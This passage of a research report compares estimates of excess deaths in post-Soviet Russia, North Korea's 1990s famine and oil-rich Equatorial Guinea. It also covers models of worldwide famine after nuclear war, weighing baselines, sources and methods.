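The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and Russia's new government freed most prices, gave away or sold thousands of state companies, and ran short of money for public services. The death rate rose from 11 per 1,000 people in 1990 to nearly 15.5 in 1994, according to figures Hern quotes in the New Statesman. Russia had enough food, and most of the country was at peace. Unlike Congo, it kept registering almost every death, so researchers broadly agree on how many people died, but they disagree about how many would have died anyway and what killed the rest.

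### Who died, and of what

Men's life expectancy in Russia fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 in 1994, according to *Autopsy on an Empire* (Brainerd and Cutler, 2005). About six years of that decline came after 1990. Women's life expectancy fell by 3.3 years between 1990 and 1994, to 71.1, according to *The Russian Mortality Crisis* (Anderson, 1997).

Most crises kill mainly small children and old people, but in Russia infant and child mortality declined during the 1990s. Between 1989 and 1994 the death rate rose by 74 percent among men aged 35 to 44 and by 59 percent among women of that age, but by only 14 percent among men aged 75 to 84. Brainerd and Cutler attribute 42 percent of the increase among men to cardiovascular disease and about a third to external causes, which include accidents, suicide, homicide and alcohol poisoning.

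People with little education fared worst. *Mortality Reversal in Russia*, by Shkolnikov, Andreev and colleagues, describes a group of men in Moscow and St Petersburg whom researchers had followed since the mid-1970s. In the 1990s, mortality rose sharply among the less educated men but did not rise among those with university degrees.

### Estimates from 1.3 million to 12.2 million

Anderson's estimate of 1.3 million excess deaths covers only the first years of the crisis. Men, Brennan and colleagues (2003), in *Russian mortality trends for 1991-2001*, counted deaths between the ages of 15 and 69 over a full decade. They compared the 12 million recorded deaths with the number expected at 1991 death rates, and with the number expected if Russian mortality had fallen by about 3 percent a year, as Czech mortality did. Cornia (2022), in *Transition, Recession and Mortality Crisis in the Former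 Soviet Bloc*, compared each year's deaths with the number in 1989.

| Estimate | Period | Ages | Baseline | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | 1989–93 | All | Death rate of 1989 | 1.3 million |
| Cornia | 1989–94 | All | Number of deaths in 1989 | 1.6 million |
| Men and colleagues | 1992–2001 | 15–69 | Death rates of 1991 | 2.8 million |
| Men and colleagues | 1992–2001 | 15–69 | Czech rate of improvement | 4.0 million |
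| Cornia | 1989–2014 | All | Number of deaths in 1989 | 12.2 million |

Cornia's figure of 12.2 million is too high as a measure of the crisis because it includes extra deaths due only to the population's ageing. Men's life expectancy had returned to its 1989 level by 2012, but this method would keep adding excess deaths after that. Cornia acknowledges the problem but lacked the age-adjusted rates to correct it.

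*The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) cites a figure of 4 million premature deaths in Russia for 1990–95. In a population of 148 million, that would require an average of 4.5 extra deaths per 1,000 people per year over the six years. The death rate was that far above its 1990 level only around its peak in 1994, so the figure is hard to reconcile with registered deaths.

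### Level, trend or comparison country

In May 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev launched an anti-drinking campaign that restricted alcohol production and raised prices. At the campaign's height, official alcohol sales had fallen by as much as two-thirds. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2013), in *The end of the Soviet Union's anti-alcohol campaign*, estimate that it prevented about 400,000 deaths a year. The campaign officially ended in 1988, but alcohol stayed expensive for a while, so a 1990 baseline partly reflects a temporary improvement. PONARS Eurasia's *Russia's Mortality Crisis* puts the rise in mortality at 60 percent when measured from 1987, compared with about 40 percent from 1990.

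One alternative is to extend the trend from before the campaign. Men's life expectancy fell from 64.4 years in 1965 to 61.7 in 1984, according to *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia*. If it had kept falling at that pace, it would have reached 60.3 in 1994, 2.7 years above the actual figure.

Russia can also be compared with countries that left communism at the same time. In 1988, life expectancy for Russian men was 2.8 years lower than the average for men in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues (2021), in *Deindustrialization and the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis*, report that this gap then grew to 10.9 years, so Russian men fell about 8 years further behind.

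| Baseline | Shortfall in men's life expectancy | Rough excess deaths in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend of 1965–84 | 2.7 years | 400,000 |
| Level of 1990 | 6 years | 670,000 |
| Central European path | 8 years | 850,000 |

The middle estimate of deaths multiplies the rise in the death rate, 4.5 per 1,000, by the population. The highest estimate lowers the 1990 death rate by 3 percent a year, the Czech rate, before subtracting it from the later rate. The lowest scales down the middle estimate by the shortfall in life expectancy, separately for men and women, and assumes that men made up two-thirds of the extra deaths.

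The trend baseline is the least robust, because life expectancy had stopped falling by 1980–84, and a flat line from 1984 would put the shortfall for men at 4.1 years instead of 2.7. Measured against the trend over a longer period, most of the crisis for men disappears, because their life expectancy recovered to 61.3 years in 1998, 1.6 years above the trend. Women's life expectancy had been rising very slowly before the campaign, so the trend predicts 74.2 years for 1994 and leaves 3.1 of the 3.3 lost years unexplained.

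The Central European baseline has the opposite weakness. It counts every Russian death that Czech-style progress against heart disease might have prevented, although Russia had failed to make such progress for decades before 1991. The resulting total is a fair measure of what Russians missed, but the deaths can't all be attributed to the collapse.

The campaign was still lowering death rates somewhat in 1991, so using that year as the baseline overstates the toll. It also understates the toll by assuming that death rates would not have improved over the next ten years. These errors offset each other, though not necessarily in full, so the 2.8 million deaths that Men and colleagues found for 1992–2001 is a reasonable central figure.

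### The end of the anti-alcohol campaign

Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that the campaign's end caused much of the crisis, both because death rates returned to their long-run trend and because some of the heavy drinkers whom the campaign had kept alive died a few years later than they would have without it.

To test this, they compared Russia's regions from 1970 to 2000. In regions where people had drunk most before 1985, deaths fell most during the campaign and rose most afterwards, especially deaths from causes linked to alcohol. The pattern remained after they allowed for each region's income, employment and private manufacturing jobs. It also appeared in other former Soviet republics, though more weakly in those with large Muslim populations, but not in Poland, Hungary or the Czech Republic, which had no similar campaign. An earlier version of the study, *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol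 Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, attributed 32 to 49 percent of the crisis to the campaign's end.

The evidence that the anti-alcohol campaign saved lives is strong, but the evidence linking it to deaths in the 1990s is weaker. People in hard-drinking regions may have responded to the same economic shock by drinking more than people elsewhere did. That would produce the same regional pattern even without the campaign, and controlling for local income and employment would not remove it. Another difficulty, which Anderson notes, is that well-off people gained most from the campaign, while poorer people lost most afterwards.

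This explanation accounts even less well for the second rise in deaths. The rouble collapsed in the financial crisis of August 1998, and from 1998 to 2001 mortality rose by 21 percent among men aged 35 to 69 and by 15 percent among women of the same age. These deaths came a decade after the campaign, so it can have postponed few of them.

Drinking remains a major cause in both periods. Cornia cites estimates that consumption rose from 11.8 litres of alcohol per person in 1989 to 14.5 in 1993, and concludes that alcohol contributed to 27 to 40 percent of the rise in male mortality. The true share could be higher, because doctors recorded some alcohol deaths as heart disease. In a study of 25,000 autopsies in the Siberian city of Barnaul, 21 percent of men whose deaths had been attributed to circulatory disease had lethal or near-lethal amounts of alcohol in their blood.

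None of this shows why people drank more. Alcohol became cheaper relative to wages, but *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* notes that state controls on alcohol ended while people were losing jobs, going unpaid and losing their savings to hyperinflation.

### Rapid privatisation

Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, blamed the rise in deaths on how quickly governments disposed of state companies. They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. A country counted as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state companies within two years, using vouchers or giveaways to insiders. Mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 percent rise in men's mortality (95 percent interval 7.9 to 17.7) and with much higher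 male unemployment. Where more than 45 percent of people belonged to a social organisation, such as a church or trade union, the link with mortality was no longer statistically significant.

Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, reanalysed the data with three changes. They recalculated the measure of privatisation, allowed a short delay before a policy could affect deaths, and let each country have its own mortality trend. According to UW–Madison, Gehlbach's university, any one of these changes greatly weakened the correlation between privatisation and mortality, and any two reduced it to zero or made it negative. They also found no sign that privatisation had raised mortality across Russia's regions, and little support for the idea that it affected mortality through unemployment.

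This seriously weakens the original finding. The few countries compared differed in dozens of ways in the early 1990s, and a result that depends on how one defines a mass privatiser cannot separate the effect of privatisation from the effects of those other differences.

Azarova and colleagues then looked for the effect in 20 towns, each dominated by a single employer. In ten of them, the main company had transferred at least 90 percent of its shares within two years, and in the other ten it had transferred less than half. They matched the towns on eight characteristics, including initial mortality, income and deaths from alcohol poisoning. In 2014–15, interviewers asked residents about their parents, siblings and male partners. This gave usable histories for 12,086 men, of whom 1,190 had died between 1992 and 1998.

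Working-age men in the fast-privatised towns had 13 percent higher mortality than those in the other towns (95 percent interval 1 to 26 percent). The difference was 17 percent before adjusting for drinking, smoking, poverty and marital status, so these factors account for only a small part of it. But the adjustment is rough, because respondents were recalling a relative's drinking from two decades earlier. The interval nearly includes zero, and it is probably too narrow, because privatisation varied by town and there were only 20 towns.

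Even if the effect is real, it explains a limited part of the crisis. The rate of premature death among Russian men rose 68 percent, from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*. If every town in Russia had privatised fast and this had raised mortality by 13 percent, other causes would still have raised the rate by 49 percent.

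### Losing work and status

Privatisation was only one way Russians lost secure work. Scheiring and colleagues followed 514 medium-sized towns in European Russia, comparing each town with itself over time. Male mortality rose more where industrial employment fell more, and so did hazardous drinking, whether or not alcohol had become easier to get. The loss of industrial jobs fits the timing of both waves of deaths better than the end of the anti-alcohol campaign does, and it would make drinking partly a result of the economic collapse instead of a rival explanation for the deaths.

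Large Soviet employers often ran housing, clinics, canteens, nurseries and holiday homes, and after privatisation they handed these to town governments that could not afford them. A man who lost his job could therefore also lose his doctor and his standing in the town. In the towns that Azarova and colleagues studied, men who were not working in the 1990s had 40 percent higher mortality than unskilled manual workers. Some were probably out of work because they were already ill, so the figure overstates the effect of unemployment.

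Brainerd and Cutler tested six explanations for the rise in deaths, using data from 23 countries and a Russian household survey. They found that alcohol and stress about the future mattered about equally, and that neither poor diet nor material deprivation explained the rise. They could not explain a large part of the increase with their data.

### Health care and food

Russian health care was in a terrible state. Anderson cites a survey from the early 1990s in which one hospital in seven had no running water. Vaccination lapsed, and diphtheria cases quadrupled between 1992 and 1993. According to Cornia, more hospital patients died of curable diseases.

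Poor health care helps explain why Russians already died younger than western Europeans, but it explains much less of the sudden rise in deaths after 1990. Failing hospitals should also have increased deaths among infants and cancer patients, yet infant mortality fell and cancer mortality barely changed. Nor can worse care explain a doubling of deaths from violence and accidents, except for those deaths that a working ambulance service would have prevented.

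Hunger explains almost none of the rise in deaths. Russians spent much less on food, but they had eaten well before and could switch to cheaper products. In neighbouring Ukraine, where the economy also collapsed, officials recorded almost 800,000 deaths in 1995, of which 25 were from starvation. Deaths rose most in Russia's richer, more urban and more industrial regions, which also suggests that losing a way of life did more damage than absolute poverty.

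Between 1989 and 1995 employment fell by 12 percent in Poland and 22 percent in Hungary, but neither country had anything like Russia's death toll. Cornia counts about 30,000 excess deaths in Poland in 1990–91, or 0.4 per 1,000 people a year, and mortality there was soon falling. Hungarian men lost 1.5 years of life expectancy, a quarter of the Russian loss. Cornia credits Central Europe's job programmes, rising health budgets and functioning police and courts. Scheiring and colleagues also think social and economic policies protected Hungarians. But these countries had shorter recessions too, and no anti-alcohol campaign whose effects were wearing off, so the comparison cannot show how many Russians the same policies would have saved.

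## North Korea and Equatorial Guinea: high mortality under stable governments

Russia's deaths followed the collapse of a state, but many people in North Korea and Equatorial Guinea died early under governments that never lost control. North Korea's famine of the 1990s probably caused 500,000 to 600,000 excess deaths, although some estimates exceed three million. Equatorial Guinea grew rich on oil in the same decade, yet in 2011 more than one child in ten died before the age of five.

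### Who received food in North Korea

About 30 percent of North Koreans worked on farms and received grain at harvest. Most others depended on state rations, which varied with age and occupation. North Korean farming needed fertiliser, fuel and electric irrigation, and harvests shrank when subsidised Soviet supplies ended. *The DPRK Famine of 1994-2000* (Lee, 2005) reports that the state cut an ordinary worker's ration from 700 grams of grain a day to 492 between 1973 and 1992. In 1994 China, the main supplier of imported maize, cut its maize exports to North Korea by 80 percent. Death rates were already rising when floods struck in the summer of 1995.

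The government suspended rations in four northern and eastern provinces in 1994 and banned food shipments to them. Andrew Natsios, a former head of the US aid agency, later told a UN inquiry that the government also kept foreign aid out of the northeast for two years. He did not think the leaders had caused the famine deliberately, the South China Morning Post reported, but said they put the regime's survival ahead of feeding people. Many escapees told Human Rights Watch that rations went first to the Pyongyang elite and to senior party, army and police officials. Farmers could hide grain or grow food on private plots, so workers in the industrial cities of the northeast were among the worst hit. In China's famine, by contrast, the cities had been protected.

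For *Famine, Mortality, and Migration*, Robinson, Lee and colleagues surveyed 381 North Koreans who had crossed into China about their households. About half of the households relied mainly on government rations in 1995. In 1997 only 4 percent did, and 44 percent lived mainly by foraging. Of the households that were foraging in 1998, 53 percent had lost at least one member since 1995, compared with 28 percent of the others.

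North Korea also bought less food abroad once aid began to arrive. Haggard and Noland (2005) calculate in *Hunger and Human Rights* that if the country had kept commercial imports at their 1993 level and received the same aid, it would have had enough grain for normal consumption every year. They acknowledge that donors might then have given less. In 1999 the government bought 40 fighter jets and 8 military helicopters, but less than 200,000 tonnes of grain on commercial terms.

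Haggard and Noland also find that the total grain supply always exceeded the minimum people needed to survive, which would make distribution the main problem. This is less certain, because at their minimum of 167 kilograms per person, 22 million people needed about 3.7 million tonnes a year, and the North Korean figures Lee collected put the 1997 supply at 3.3 to 4.0 million tonnes.

### How refugee interviews led to three million deaths

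North Korea did not allow random surveys of mortality, so aid groups questioned people who had fled to China. A South Korean charity, the Korean Buddhist Sharing Movement, found death rates in refugees' families of 89 per 1,000 in 1996 and 196 per 1,000 in 1997. Its interviews produced an estimate of 3.5 million deaths by late 1997. Moon, in *How big is the North Korean army*, finds this estimate unconvincing because the refugees came from the worst-hit region, and Lee notes that it also includes people who would have died anyway.

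A more careful survey, *Mortality in North Korean migrant households* (Robinson, Lee and colleagues, 1999), covered 440 adults at 15 randomly chosen sites in China. Their households' death rate averaged 42.8 per 1,000 a year in 1995–97, compared with an official national rate of 5.5 in 1993. Robinson and colleagues declined to estimate a national toll from this, but the Los Angeles Times did, and reported 2.1 million excess deaths. Haggard and Noland say such a calculation gives more than 2.6 million, which they consider almost certainly too high.

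The main problem with applying the survey to the whole country is that 84 percent of the 381 migrants came from North and South Hamgyong, two northeastern provinces with less than a quarter of the country's people. These provinces had the highest death rates in North Korea even before the famine. North Hamgyong grew only 91 kilograms of grain per person a year in 1993–97, compared with a national average of 222. In the survey, 43 percent of households from North Hamgyong had lost someone, compared with 14 percent of the 37 households from more distant provinces. If the death rate of 42.8 applied only to the 4.8 million people of the two Hamgyong provinces, it would mean about 520,000 excess deaths in three years, about a fifth of the result for the whole country.

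Lee thinks the refugees' experience was too extreme to represent even Hamgyong. Refugees in one survey said they had received 30 grams of food a day at the end of 1997, whereas townspeople in the two provinces received more than 210 grams according to official figures. But the official figures may be too high. The United Nations estimated that rations across the country averaged only about 100 grams a day in 1997, and the 381 migrants reported 81 grams.

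Robinson and colleagues also asked migrants about relatives' households that had sent nobody to China. They found death rates in those households at least as high as in the migrants' own, so high mortality was not confined to households with a migrant. The relatives' households are not an independent sample, however, because the migrants described them and relatives often live in the same area.

Refugee surveys can also miss deaths because, as in Cambodia, they leave out families with no survivors. The households in this survey also contained few small children or old people, and adjusting for age raised the average death rate for 1995–98 from 37.3 to 41.8 per 1,000. These errors are small compared with the error from applying the northeast's death rate to the whole country.

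Another estimate of 3 million deaths is unreliable because it assumed that the number of delegates in North Korea's national assembly was still proportional to the population. The country had elected one delegate for every 30,000 people, and it elected the same number in 1990 and 1998, although the population should have grown by 3 million. But the government had dropped the fixed ratio from its election law before the 1998 vote.

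### Borrowing China's death rates

Goodkind and West (2001), in *The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact*, estimated 600,000 to 1 million excess deaths for 1995–2000. They calculated the upper figure by adding the rise in China's death rate during the Great Leap Forward to North Korea's 1994 death rate. They based the lower figure on a 1998 survey of child malnutrition. Data from other Asian countries suggested that this level of malnutrition would correspond to an infant mortality rate of 87 per 1,000, compared with the 136 implied by the Chinese pattern, so they reduced the toll accordingly.

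Lee objects that the two famines were too different for this comparison. China's lasted about three years and killed mainly peasants, while North Korea's lasted at least six and was worse in the cities. Goodkind (2015), in *On the Study of Population Structure of Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, now agrees that there is no reason to think North Korean mortality followed the Chinese pattern. That removes the basis for the figure of 1 million.

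Lee's own estimate is that the official civilian population in 2000 was 580,000 to 690,000 below a projection from the 1993 census. This shortfall includes lost births, though some writers cite it as a death toll. Kim, in *The Demographic Impacts of Prolonged Famine in North Korea*, estimates about 100,000 lost births by 2000. Subtracting them leaves 480,000 to 590,000.

### What the censuses of 1993 and 2008 add

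North Korea's 2008 census allowed demographers to reconstruct how the population had changed since the 1993 census, as others had done for Ukraine and Cambodia. They first had to account for 691,027 people, probably mostly soldiers, who were included in the 1993 total but missing from that census's tables by age. Without them, the 2008 census showed more men in their thirties than the 1993 tables showed in the same birth cohorts.

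Jeon, Kim and Park (2015), in *A Study on the Population Structure of Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, assigned ages to these people using the ages of soldiers in 2008. They then projected the population forwards from 1993 and backwards from 2008. The two projections did not match in 1998 until the researchers assumed higher mortality in the preceding years, which lowered men's life expectancy in 1997 from 63.0 to 60.9 years. They estimated 490,000 excess deaths if death rates would otherwise have stayed at the 1993 level, and 574,000 if they would have fallen by 0.6 percent a year. People aged 60 and over accounted for about 40 percent of the deaths, and children under ten for at least a quarter.

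Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012), in *Demographic Changes in North Korea (1993-2008)*, used the same two censuses but reached a lower toll.

| Estimate | Evidence | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Buddhist Sharing Movement | Refugee interviews | 1995–97 | 3.5 million (all deaths) |
| Robinson and colleagues' rates, applied nationally by others | Refugee interviews | 1995–97 | 2.1–2.6 million |
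| Goodkind and West | China's famine and child malnutrition | 1995–2000 | 600,000–1 million |
| Jeon and colleagues | Two censuses | 1995–2000 | 490,000–574,000 |
| Kim | Two censuses | 1996–2000 | 336,000 |
| Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek | Two censuses | 1990s famine | 240,000–420,000 |

The three census studies differ mainly in how they spread deaths over the fifteen years. Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek estimate 600,000 to 850,000 excess deaths from 1993 to 2008, but attribute fewer than half of the upper figure to the famine. They assume mortality was back to its 1993 level by 2000, so to match the 2008 census, life expectancy must have fallen by three years between 2000 and 2008, even though surveys found child malnutrition declining in that period. Kim counts no excess deaths after 2005, although men's life expectancy in 2006 was still 3.7 years below its 1993 level, so Kim's baseline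 treats much of the decline as normal. Jeon and colleagues' range is more convincing, and it agrees with a separate reconstruction by Goodkind and others, who found 500,000 to 600,000 excess deaths. That is about 4 extra deaths per 1,000 people a year for six years, close to the rise in Russia's death rate at its peak in 1994.

### Why official figures may be too low

North Korean families had to report each death to the office that issued their food, and then lost the dead person's ration, so many probably delayed or said nothing. The health ministry told American visitors in 1997 that 58 of every 1,000 children died before age five in 1996, but the government later gave the United Nations a figure of 40. *Mortality Change of North Korean People and its Association with State Production* (2012) concludes that the authorities understated mortality, partly for political reasons. The official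 death rate for 1998 was 9.3 per 1,000, while Kim's reconstruction gives 11.3.

Census reconstructions avoid much of this problem, but they depend on accurate counts. If officials had added 1 percent to the 2008 population, they would have hidden about 240,000 deaths. An undercount in 1993 would also hide deaths, and a check by Jeon and colleagues suggests that the 1993 census was about 1 percent less complete than the 2008 census. Missed emigrants would instead inflate the estimated toll, as in Ukraine. An estimated 50,000 to 150,000 North Koreans were staying in China in the late 1990s, though many intended to go home.

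### Equatorial Guinea's oil

Equatorial Guinea is a former Spanish colony of about a million people in central Africa. Its first president, Francisco Macías Nguema, drove perhaps a third of the population into exile. His nephew Teodoro Obiang overthrew him in 1979 and was still president more than forty years later. American companies found a large offshore oilfield in 1995. Annual economic output per person rose from a few hundred dollars in the early 1990s to about $20,000 by 2008.

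Health improved much more slowly. Life expectancy rose from about 50 years in the mid-1990s to the high fifties by 2011. In Portugal, which had similar output per head, it was about 80 that year. The child mortality figures below for the three African countries come from national household surveys in 2011 and 2012.

| Country | Output per head, 2011 | Deaths before age five per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
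| Portugal | $23,000 | 4 |
| Equatorial Guinea | $20,000 | 113 |
| Gabon | $10,000 | 65 |
| Cameroon | $1,400 | 122 |

Output per head overstates what Equatorial Guineans received, because foreign oil companies took a large share of the profits. Even so, Equatorial Guinea's government had far more money per person than Cameroon's, yet child survival was barely better than in Cameroon. The government spent most of its budget on construction and only a few percent on health.

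As with Russia, the number of excess deaths depends on the comparison country. Equatorial Guinea had roughly 36 births per 1,000 people a year. Compared with Portugal, it lost about 4 extra children per 1,000 people annually, similar to the rate in North Korea's famine. The figure falls to 1.7 compared with Gabon and to zero compared with Cameroon. Gabon, another oil producer in the region, is a fairer comparison than Portugal, which is too demanding a standard for a country that had been poor fifteen years earlier.

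Many of these deaths could have been prevented cheaply. In 2004 the oil company Marathon and its partners began paying for a malaria programme with the government on Bioko, the island where the capital then was. *Marked Increase in Child Survival after Four Years of Intensive Malaria Control* (Kleinschmidt et al., 2009) reports that deaths before age five there fell from 152 to 55 per 1,000 births in four years. The study had no comparison island, so other improvements may have contributed.

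### Does oil revenue make governments neglect health?

Governments funded by taxes need a healthy, productive population and some cooperation from taxpayers. According to a theory that some writers now extend to AI revenue, a government funded by oil needs neither. In *The resource curse and child mortality, 1961–2011*, Wigley (2017) tested the theory's implications for health across 167 countries and found that those with little oil and gas reduced child mortality faster than those with a lot. Cockx and Francken (2014), in *Extending the concept of the resource curse*, found that public health spending was lower in countries that depended more on natural resources.

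Dependence on oil is a poor measure of wealth, however. A badly governed country may depend on oil because its other industries have failed, so bad government may cause both the dependence and the poor health. *Oil, Growth, and Health* (Cotet and Tsui 2013) used the size of countries' oil endowments instead, and found that oil was associated with falling infant mortality and longer lives. Both results could be right if oil money improves health, but by less than the same income from other sources would.

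Researchers also dispute the political part of the theory. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil did help autocrats stay in power after about 1980, once governments had taken over revenue that had gone to foreign companies. In Equatorial Guinea, dictatorship came almost three decades before the oil boom, so oil can at most have helped to preserve it.

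North Korea fits the theory less well. Its rulers had no oil and relied on farmers and factory workers, yet let many of them starve. Factories had stopped for lack of fuel and materials, which probably made their workers less valuable to the state, and food aid made it easier for the government to neglect them. But the government's secrecy, its commitment to growing its own food and its control over travel also contributed to the deaths, and none of these depends on where a state gets its revenue.

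The two countries show that rulers can stay in power for decades while many of their people die of preventable causes, even when national income is large. They don't show how often this happens, because both stand out for their bad results. Like Equatorial Guinea, Oman was an autocracy living on oil, but it spent heavily on clinics and vaccination. Its death rate for children under five fell from about 200 per 1,000 in 1970 to about 12 per 1,000 in 2010. Oman's sultan needed taxpayers no more than Obiang did, so the source of their revenue cannot explain the difference between Oman and Equatorial Guinea.

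## Failure of food and power supplies worldwide: what the models predict

During North Korea's famine, other countries sent grain and some hungry people could walk into China. If food and power supplies failed worldwide, there might be no country with food to spare and nowhere to flee. Nothing comparable has happened in modern times, so estimates of the death toll come from models. Most cover famine after a nuclear war, and a smaller number cover the loss of electricity and industry.

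### From burning cities to failed harvests

The best-known estimates of famine deaths after a nuclear war come from Xia and colleagues (2022), who combined a climate model, a crop model and a fishery model. Large firestorms in bombed cities can lift soot into the stratosphere, where it spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. In the study's smallest scenario, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons and the fires send up 5 million tonnes of soot, which cools the world's cropland by as much as 1.5 °C. In the largest, the United States, its allies and Russia use 4,400 weapons and the fires send up 150 million tonnes, which cools cropland by as much as 14.8 °C. For comparison, the world's surface was about 5 °C cooler in the last ice age than it is now.

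The crop model estimates how maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would grow in these conditions. Calories from the four crops fall by 7 percent in the smallest scenario, by up to 50 percent with 47 million tonnes of soot, and by about 90 percent with 150 million tonnes. Xia and colleagues assume that all other crops decline by the same percentage, and that meat and milk decline with pasture and feed. Fish decline less because the oceans cool slowly, but they cannot make up for the lost food because the world produces 24 times as much crop as wild-caught fish by dry weight.

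The last step is to calculate the calories available per person in each country in the second year, assuming that people eat all stored food in the first.

### Turning missing calories into deaths

Xia and colleagues set a minimum of 1,911 kilocalories (kcal) a day, enough on average to keep an underweight person alive and working. They assume each country gives this amount to as many people as it can and nothing to anyone else.

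People without food = population × (1 − calories available per person / 1,911)

They apply this to every country that falls short and add up the results.

| Soot (million tonnes) | War | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India–Pakistan | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | India–Pakistan | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | India–Pakistan | 97 million | 1.43 billion | 21% |
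| 37 | India–Pakistan | 127 million | 2.08 billion | 31% |
| 47 | India–Pakistan | 164 million | 2.51 billion | 37% |
| 150 | United States and allies–Russia | 360 million | 5.34 billion | 80% |

The shares are of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the modelled countries in 2010. In a population of 8 billion, the shares in the last two rows would equal about 3.0 and 6.4 billion people.

Many of the people without food live far from the war. With 47 million tonnes of soot, China loses 82 percent of its food calories and the United States 79 percent, while India loses 18 percent and Pakistan 16 percent. The losses differ because the cooling damages farming most in the north. These figures leave out bomb damage in the warring countries.

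### Trade and animal feed

All these tolls rest on the assumption that international food trade stops completely. Xia and colleagues reduce each country's supply of each food to what it produces itself, so a country that imports half its wheat loses half its wheat. Even with normal harvests and no war, the loss of trade would leave about 5 percent of people, or 350 million, without food. The toll in the smallest war is lower than that only because the table also counts half of the grain now fed to livestock as food for people. With that grain, the world would have 13.5 percent more food than in 2010, but much of it would be in countries that didn't need it.

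The 2.5 billion deaths projected for the largest India–Pakistan war depend on food not being shared. Xia and colleagues find that there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the feed grain, wasted no food at home and distributed food equally across the world. In the war between the United States and Russia, sharing could not make up the shortage. So little would grow that using half the feed for people would only change the fall in world food supply from 81 to 77 percent.

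A complete halt to trade is an extreme assumption, but governments do restrict exports when food is short. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, cites the 2007–08 rice crisis, when a far smaller shock led governments to do this. He also notes that there are no clear ideas for keeping trade going after a nuclear war.

### Why real famines rarely follow the calorie rule

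No government distributes food by giving some people exactly enough and the rest nothing. How much this matters depends on the size of the shortage, as the example of a hypothetical country of 10 million people shows.

| Food supply as a share of the minimum | Deaths under the rule | Daily intake if everyone shares equally |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 million | 1,815 kcal |
| 80% | 2 million | 1,529 kcal |
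| 50% | 5 million | 956 kcal |
| 25% | 7.5 million | 478 kcal |

In the first row, equal sharing would leave everyone slightly thinner and probably kill few people. In the last row, equal sharing would kill almost everyone, so the rule gives the lowest toll the food supply allows. The rule therefore tends to overstate deaths in mild shortages and understate them in severe ones.

China's famine offers a rough test of the rule. In Sichuan in 1959, villagers had about two-thirds of the grain they needed, so the rule predicts that a third would die. Peng's figures imply just over 7 million excess deaths over the whole famine, about a tenth of the province's roughly 70 million people. People can survive for a time by losing weight, moving less and eating wild plants.

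For North Korea, the rule could predict too few deaths or too many, depending on the estimate of food supply. If Haggard and Noland are right that the country always had enough grain for survival, the rule predicts no deaths. With the lowest supply figure that Lee collected for 1997, it predicts about 2.4 million. The actual toll was probably 500,000 to 600,000, and it depended heavily on who received rations.

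The rule also leaves out disease, so it can't account for a hungry person who catches typhus or a nurse who is too weak to work.

*Compounding Effect of Harsh Climate and Societal Disruptions on Food Prices* (2025) cites estimates that the famine of 1696–97, caused by cold weather, killed 25 to 33 percent of Finland's people and about 20 percent of those in Estonia and Livonia. A toll of 80 percent is far outside this experience, but it would follow a 90 percent crop loss lasting for years, which is also far outside it. The conversion rule is a serious weakness in the estimates for the smaller wars. For the largest wars, any realistic rule would give billions of deaths without new sources of food.

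### How much soot, and what newer research changes

The soot estimates may be the weakest part of these predictions. Jehn reports that nuclear winter is anywhere from impossible to certain, depending on the estimate of how readily modern cities would burn. Researchers at Los Alamos, a United States weapons laboratory, expect much less severe cooling, but others can't easily check their calculations because the data and code are hard to obtain. Critics say the group behind Xia and colleagues' work makes overly pessimistic assumptions. Many of the famine studies use the same few climate simulations, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

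The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) left the dispute unresolved. The committee ran no models of its own and concluded that uncertainty grows at every step from the weapons to the effects on society. It thought countries were more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them, and its large scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in Xia and colleagues' largest war. It recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios on different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. According to Jehn, no such project existed as of February 2026.

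Newer studies mostly add effects that earlier models left out. PreventionWeb's *Simulating unthinkable models show nuclear winter food production plunge* reports that Penn State researchers modelled how nuclear winter would reduce maize harvests, and proposed stockpiling seeds of faster-growing varieties suited to the cold. Jehn cites a 2026 finding that deeper ground frost would probably disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere. He also warns that nobody has calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter, and the first growth-chamber trials were still under way.

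Ozone loss adds very few deaths compared with the famine. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) finds more than 75,000 extra skin-cancer deaths in some cases.

### How many deaths preparation could prevent

Xia and colleagues leave out most ways farmers and governments might adapt. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, add such adaptations to the scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot. Their model allocates the available food month by month over ten years. It calculates the share of people who could receive 2,100 kcal a day in the worst month if everyone else received nothing.

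| Measures, each added to those above | Share fed without trade | Share fed with trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste, and some feed and biofuel crops diverted to people | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing of stocks, and priority for people over animals and biofuel | 51% | 69% |
| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

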